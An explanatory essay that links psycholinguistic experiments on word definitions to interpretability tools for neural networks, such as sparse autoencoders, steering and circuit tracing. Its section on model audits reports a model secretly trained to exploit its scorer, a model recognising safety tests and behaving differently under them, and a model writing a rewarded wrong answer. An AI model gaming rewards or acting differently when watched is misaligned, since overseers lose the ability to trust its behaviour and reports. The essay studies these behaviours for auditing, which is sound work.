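A description of an activation can be accurate even if nothing later in the network uses what it describes. Psychologists had the same worry about definitions. Defining *bachelor* as "unmarried man" may predict every judgement speakers make about the word, but speakers may not use that definition when they understand the word. In the 1970s researchers began to test this, and the results turned many psychologists against componential semantics.

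### The hidden negative in "bachelor"

People usually take longer to understand sentences with negatives. In 1975 Janet Dean Fodor, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett used this to test whether people understand a word by recovering its definition. If they recover "man who is not married" when they read *bachelor*, the hidden *not* should slow them down.

Researchers timed participants as they judged whether arguments were valid. One argument was that if practically all the men in a room are not married, then few of them have wives. Other versions replaced *not married* with *unmarried* or *bachelors*. The experiment also included verbs such as *doubt* and *deny*, which have no negative prefix but go with words like *any*, as negatives do.

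People found the arguments with words like *bachelor* significantly easier than the matching arguments with *not*. For *unmarried* and *doubt*, the advantage was small and not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that people don't process *bachelor* as if it contained a negative, and so don't break it down into a definition.

Gonsalves (1990), in *The Representation of Word Meaning*, replied that Katz's theory predicts these results if we look at which markers the negative applies to. In this analysis, *The man is married* contains a chain of five markers, which together attribute to the man a property that is a social state consisting in having a spouse. *Not married* denies the whole chain, so any of the five markers could be the one that fails. *Unmarried* denies only the last three markers, which leaves three possibilities. In *bachelor* the negative applies to a single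 marker at the bottom, (Has Wife), which leaves one. The order of difficulty matches the order of these numbers.

The explanation depends heavily on how Gonsalves drew the trees. A bachelor is an unmarried man, so we might expect the entry for *bachelor* to include the chain for *unmarried*, with its three possibilities. *Bachelor* would then lose its advantage over *unmarried*. The reply shows that a theory of components can accommodate the results, but it would be more convincing if Gonsalves had used something other than the response times to decide where the negative goes.

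### Definitions in one piece

Another reply is that people recover a familiar definition all at once. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, suggest that definitions might be "chunked", so that a complex one takes no longer to process than a simple one. Goddard similarly denies that listeners take words apart as they hear them.

This reply would also explain an experiment that the psychologist Walter Kintsch reported in 1974. People listened to a sentence for its meaning and pressed a button when they heard a particular speech sound. In an earlier study, people had responded more slowly when the sound came just after a rare word, presumably because the word took up some of their attention. Kintsch compared words whose meanings differed in complexity. *Convince* supposedly means "cause to believe", so it should demand more attention than *believe*, but people responded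 equally fast after both.

In *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading*, Rayner and Duffy (1986) got a similar result by tracking readers' eyes. Readers looked longer at rare words than at common ones, but they didn't look longer at causative or negative verbs than at simpler verbs. So the two methods can detect that a word is difficult. They would miss the use of a definition only if it took no measurable effort, which is the chunking reply. But if that reply is correct, these response times can't be evidence for definitions either.

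Complexity can also help people remember. The psychologist Dedre Gentner found in 1981 that people were better at remembering who had received something after a sentence with *sold* than after one with *gave* or *sent*. *Sold* is the most complex of the three because it involves two exchanges, of goods and of money. Gonsalves explains the result by counting how often each participant appears in the verb's meaning. The buyer and the seller have more connections in *sold*, so one is a better reminder of the other.

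Later researchers did find that some complex verbs take longer to process. Gennari and Poeppel (2003), in *Processing correlates of lexical semantic complexity*, reported slower responses to verbs for events with a causal structure than to verbs for states. McKoon and Macfarland, in *Event templates in the lexical representations of verbs*, also found that people were slower to recognise verbs with more complex structures.

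Some of these effects may not be reliable. Levinson, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking Events in English*, tested sentences from three earlier studies, with between 48 and 131 people in each task:

| More complex verb | Simpler verb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *chipped* the tiles | *banged* the tiles | No reliable difference in three tasks |
| *inspected* the crime scene | *disliked* his partner | No reliable difference in three tasks |
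| *angered* the actress | *hated* the actress | About 12% slower in the one task used |

The difference between *angered* and *hated* remained when Levinson and colleagues used GPT-2 probabilities to control for how predictable each word was. The timing evidence is therefore no longer uniformly negative, though it is weaker than defenders of components would like.

### Is John closer to Mary when he hits her?

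In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) tried to detect the structure of a definition without timing anyone. In this experiment, the one Goddard disputed, people rated how closely related the subject and object of a verb were. If *John killed Mary* contains a hidden second clause about Mary's death, the two names should seem less closely related than in *John hit Mary*.

They first checked that such ratings could reveal differences that the grammar doesn't show. *John ate an apple* relates John to a particular apple, whereas *John wanted an apple* may not, since any apple might have done. People's ratings reflected this difference. But the ratings for verbs like *kill* were no lower than those for verbs like *hit*, and many cognitive scientists came to regard this result as decisive evidence against definitions.

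Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, objects that this was the wrong kind of check. The difference between *ate* and *wanted* does not depend on either verb having parts, so detecting it doesn't show that the ratings would detect parts in *kill*. Testing *kill* directly could not settle the matter, because a negative result might only mean that the method was insensitive.

Gergely and Bever (1986), in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs*, tested the method on a sentence with two explicit clauses. They compared *John killed Bill* with *John caused Bill to die*, and the ratings were the same. Since the method couldn't detect the second clause even when it was spelled out, its failure to find one in *kill* was very weak evidence that none is there.

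Gergely and Bever also found what does affect the ratings. People rated Harry as more closely related to the man in *Harry saw the man* than in *Harry saw a man*, and a reporter as more closely related to glasses she broke than to news she broke. Gergely and Bever concluded that verbs like *kill* do have semantic parts, although these parts do not amount to a definition.

A decade later, de Almeida and Fodor (1996) tried again with a different method in *Still Looking for Structural Complexity Effects in Lexical Concepts*. People read a sentence, saw its verb too briefly to notice it, and then responded to the noun that had been the verb's object. Their response times differed between verbs like *expect* and verbs like *persuade* (p < 0.001), but not between causative verbs and other transitive verbs (p = 0.38). This is better evidence than the ratings, because thinking about the situation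 is less likely to influence response times. But Pitt's objection still applies, since the difference between *expect* and *persuade* may be grammatical.

These experiments did not refute components, but they showed how little support there was for concluding that people use an analysis because it predicts what they say. In all of them, researchers had to infer a hidden structure from ratings or response times, because nobody could remove MALE from a speaker's mind and see whether the speaker could still understand *uncle*.

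### Removing a part

Researchers can do almost exactly this with a network. They can set a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to zero, as Chanin and colleagues did with the latent for *short*, or increase it, and see how the network's output changes. Hoang and colleagues compare the altered output with the output from the full reconstruction rather than the original activation, so that they don't mistake the SAE's reconstruction errors for effects of the latent.

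Even this test can mislead. Suppose that two entries of an activation always have the same value in ordinary text, but the next layer uses only the first. An SAE can rebuild both with one latent, whose direction is (0.71, 0.71). On the activation (1, 1), the latent's strength is 1.41, and setting that strength to zero changes the activation to (0, 0). The number that the next layer uses falls from 1 to 0, so the latent passes the test, even though the second entry of its direction has no effect on the network.

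Removing a latent can therefore show that it contains something the network uses, but not that the network uses it as a unit. In the example, we could discover that the network uses only the first entry by changing the entries separately, because (1, 0) would have the same effect as (1, 1) and (0, 1) would have none. The test also needs a control, because if removing or exchanging arbitrary directions had the same effect, we would learn nothing about the dictionary.

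### Random dictionaries

In 2026 Anton Korznikov and colleagues added such controls. They trained several kinds of SAE in which some of the weights kept their random starting values. In one version the decoder's directions were random, and in another the encoder was random, so that chance determined when each latent was active. They compared the best results of these dictionaries with those of fully trained ones:

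| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying because it tests what the network uses. Part of the explanation may be that such tests exchange many latents at once. Hoang and colleagues used a similar test in which the model has to place Paris in Japan while keeping the city's other attributes, such as its language. Their procedure looks for the smallest set of latents that does this across many cities. It selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 latents, depending on the kind of SAE.

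In a large random dictionary, many latents together can partly match a direction that the network might use. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. The best of 65,536 random directions in that space has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any given direction, but a weighted sum of the best 100 would reach about 0.56. Editing a group of latents can therefore change the right fact even if none of them corresponds to a variable in the network. A random dictionary is much less likely to pass tests that change only one latent or a few.

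Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from known features. Their SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The 9% figure depends on how they constructed the data, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg would expect SAEs to recover common features first. Still, the result is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them.

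In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. In many settings, the latents from the random networks were about as easy to label as those from the trained ones. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a latent for a common word and a labelling model can describe it correctly.

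This is the mistake the psychologists warned about, because the label fits the texts but the network does not use the feature. Both studies show that high scores for labels, which researchers once treated as evidence of success, are not evidence that a network uses the labelled features. Neither shows that SAEs trained on real networks find only features like this.

### Detecting and steering

If latents were the network's own variables, we might expect them to be better than other tools for detecting a concept or controlling the output. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. As Peng and colleagues report in their defence of SAEs, classifiers that used SAE latents did not outperform classifiers that used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly. This was also true when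 examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or one answer was much more common than the other.

That year a Google DeepMind team led by Lewis Smith, the critic of the strong feature hypothesis, reported a similar disappointment. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike those in the training data. They hoped that a classifier using only a few meaningful latents would handle new kinds of request better than one that could use any pattern in the activations. The unrestricted classifier did better, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

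These results matter a great deal for choosing a detector, but less for understanding what networks use. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier given only the latents is at a disadvantage. A good classifier can also rely on information that the network does not use. The failures show that SAEs lose useful information, but they don't show that the network makes no use of the latents SAEs do find.

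Steering is closer to the question, because it changes what the network does. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, a model has to answer a request while also bringing in a given concept. It might have to recommend a place to visit and mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept, and the three scores are combined so that a failure on one pulls down the total. These are averages over Gemma models of two sizes:

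| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Adding a direction trained for the purpose | 0.543 |
| Adding the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Increasing an SAE latent | 0.165 |

The success of prompting is weak evidence about latents, because developers train models to follow instructions. The comparison with the other two directions is stronger evidence against the latents, because steering with those directions also adds a vector to the activation. If the SAE had found the direction that the model uses for a concept, adding that direction should work at least as well as adding a simple average.

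But Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best predicted whether a text contained the concept. Arad and colleagues, who distinguish input latents from output latents, chose latents for their effects instead. They gave each latent an output score, which measures whether increasing the latent makes the model more likely to write the words its direction promotes. When they discarded latents with low output scores, steering improved two to three times and became competitive with methods that train on labelled examples.

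This answers much, but not all, of the criticism from AxBench. Arad and colleagues had to find out what the latents do before they could pick good ones, so their result shows that some latents are useful for control, but not that most are. It is also consistent with Hoang and colleagues' finding that few latents have the same effect in every context.

### From biographies to rhymes

Experiments that predict a specific change give better evidence that networks use latents. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it was right about the profession only 62% of the time.

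The researchers traced which latents contributed most to the classifier's decisions, looked at the texts that activated them, and removed the latents that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, although they had used no balanced examples to choose the latents. Removing randomly chosen latents made almost no difference. A person's interpretation of the latents therefore predicted the effect of removing them, which the experiments on *bachelor* and *kill* could not test.

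Researchers at Anthropic extended this approach in 2025 with a method they call circuit tracing. It replaces the SAE with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Their latents can stand in for the layer's computation, so researchers can graph which latents influence which others between the prompt and the answer.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated latents for Texas and then answered *Austin*. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the answer became *Sacramento*. In another case, the model had to write a second line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". Latents for *rabbit* were active before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in *habit*.

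An analysis can fit a model's answers without describing how it produces them, as an arithmetic example showed. The model correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. In the graph, however, one group of latents estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Both methods give 95, so only examining the model's internals and intervening on them could show which one it used.

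Such graphs explain only part of the model. The version of a model built from transcoders gave the same next token as the original in about half of cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add what the transcoders miss back as an error term, which makes the output match but leaves that part unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases were among the successes. The evidence is strong that the model uses a Texas latent on the Dallas prompt, but it doesn't show that the millions of other latents have similar roles.

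### Latents in model audits

AI companies have also used latents to check models for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance which concept to look for. In March 2025 Anthropic reported an exercise in which researchers had secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. SAE latents helped the successful teams with the search, but searching the training data also revealed the hidden aim, so the exercise does not show that the latents were necessary.

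Anthropic looked for latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5 whose activity in safety tests had increased over training. Some of these responded to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was recognising the tests as tests. Suppressing representations of this kind made the model misbehave more often in some cases, which is evidence that the model uses them.

An example from the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. The model worked out that the answer to a problem was 24 but repeatedly wrote 48, an answer that training had wrongly rewarded. A latent that the researchers associated with panic and anxiety was active during such episodes. We can't tell from its activity alone whether the latent contributed to the mistake, resulted from it or just responded to the agitated wording of the text. Researchers could test whether it contributed by suppressing it and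 checking whether the model still wrote 48.

### Decomposing the weights

If the aim is to find what a network uses, activations may be the wrong thing to decompose. They contain all the information that reaches a certain point, including information that later layers don't use. The weights determine what the network does with that information. In the example with two equal entries, the next layer's weights are (1, 0), which shows that it doesn't use the second entry. Activations can't show this, however much ordinary text is run through the network, because the two entries are always equal on such text.

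In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues described a method for splitting weights into parts, called stochastic parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which detects one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. Training pursues three aims:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
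- Removing the others, in whole or in part, leaves the output almost unchanged.

The last aim builds the test of use into the training, because this method fails if the network still needs the components that the method marks as unnecessary. An SAE can do its task well without anyone testing what happens when a latent is removed. The components also have to add up to the real network, so they leave nothing out. Each component describes an operation and not just a piece of content, so it might capture the steps that Smith thought a list of features would miss.

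Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected parts of several toy networks, including ones built to study superposition. This is a necessary first step, but SAEs also do well on some toy problems. In a large model with billions of weights, many components may each contribute a little to every output, and then no small set of them would be enough to account for it. Somebody also has to label the components, which brings back the problems of labelling latents. The argument that this approach has the right target is so far stronger than its results.

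### A tool for discovery

A researcher can instead stop requiring a dictionary to find the network's own variables. Peng and colleagues note that SAEs do worst on tasks in which the concept is known beforehand, such as detecting basketball players or steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge. People who already know the concept can collect examples or write a prompt, so they hardly need a dictionary. SAEs do best on tasks in which the goal is to discover the concept, such as finding out which properties of a headline make people click on it.

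To learn why some headlines get more clicks, researchers train an SAE on vectors for many headlines, look for latents whose activity correlates with more clicks, and label them. One latent might respond to surprise, a familiar concept that the researchers may not have considered as an explanation. They can then have people or a language model mark which headlines in a new set are surprising. If those headlines get more clicks, the finding holds even if the network that produced the vectors never uses that latent.

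This is close to Burling's advice to anthropologists. It is also easier to defend than Katz's later view of languages as abstract objects, because it requires evidence that the dictionary is useful on new data. Many of the past objections to componential semantics then no longer matter, because a set of latents can suggest a good hypothesis even if it is incomplete, changes with the random seed or contains no smallest parts.

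Random dictionaries are still a challenge to this view. If their latents are nearly as easy to label as those of trained dictionaries, they might also be nearly as useful for generating hypotheses. Researchers could apply both kinds of dictionary to the same headlines and count how many of the resulting explanations hold up on new headlines. They could also test a language model that reads the headlines and proposes explanations directly, since current models may be good enough to make the dictionary unnecessary.

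Auditors also need more than discovery. An auditor who finds a latent for deceiving the user can follow it up by reading transcripts, changing the latent and running new tests. At first, it doesn't matter much whether the latent is one of the model's real variables. If the auditor finds no such latent, the model may not deceive anyone, or the dictionary may have missed the feature, as Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed most of the features in their artificial data. To conclude from a dictionary that something is absent, the auditor needs evidence that the dictionary covers what the model uses, and people who take the pragmatic view have given up the claim that it does.
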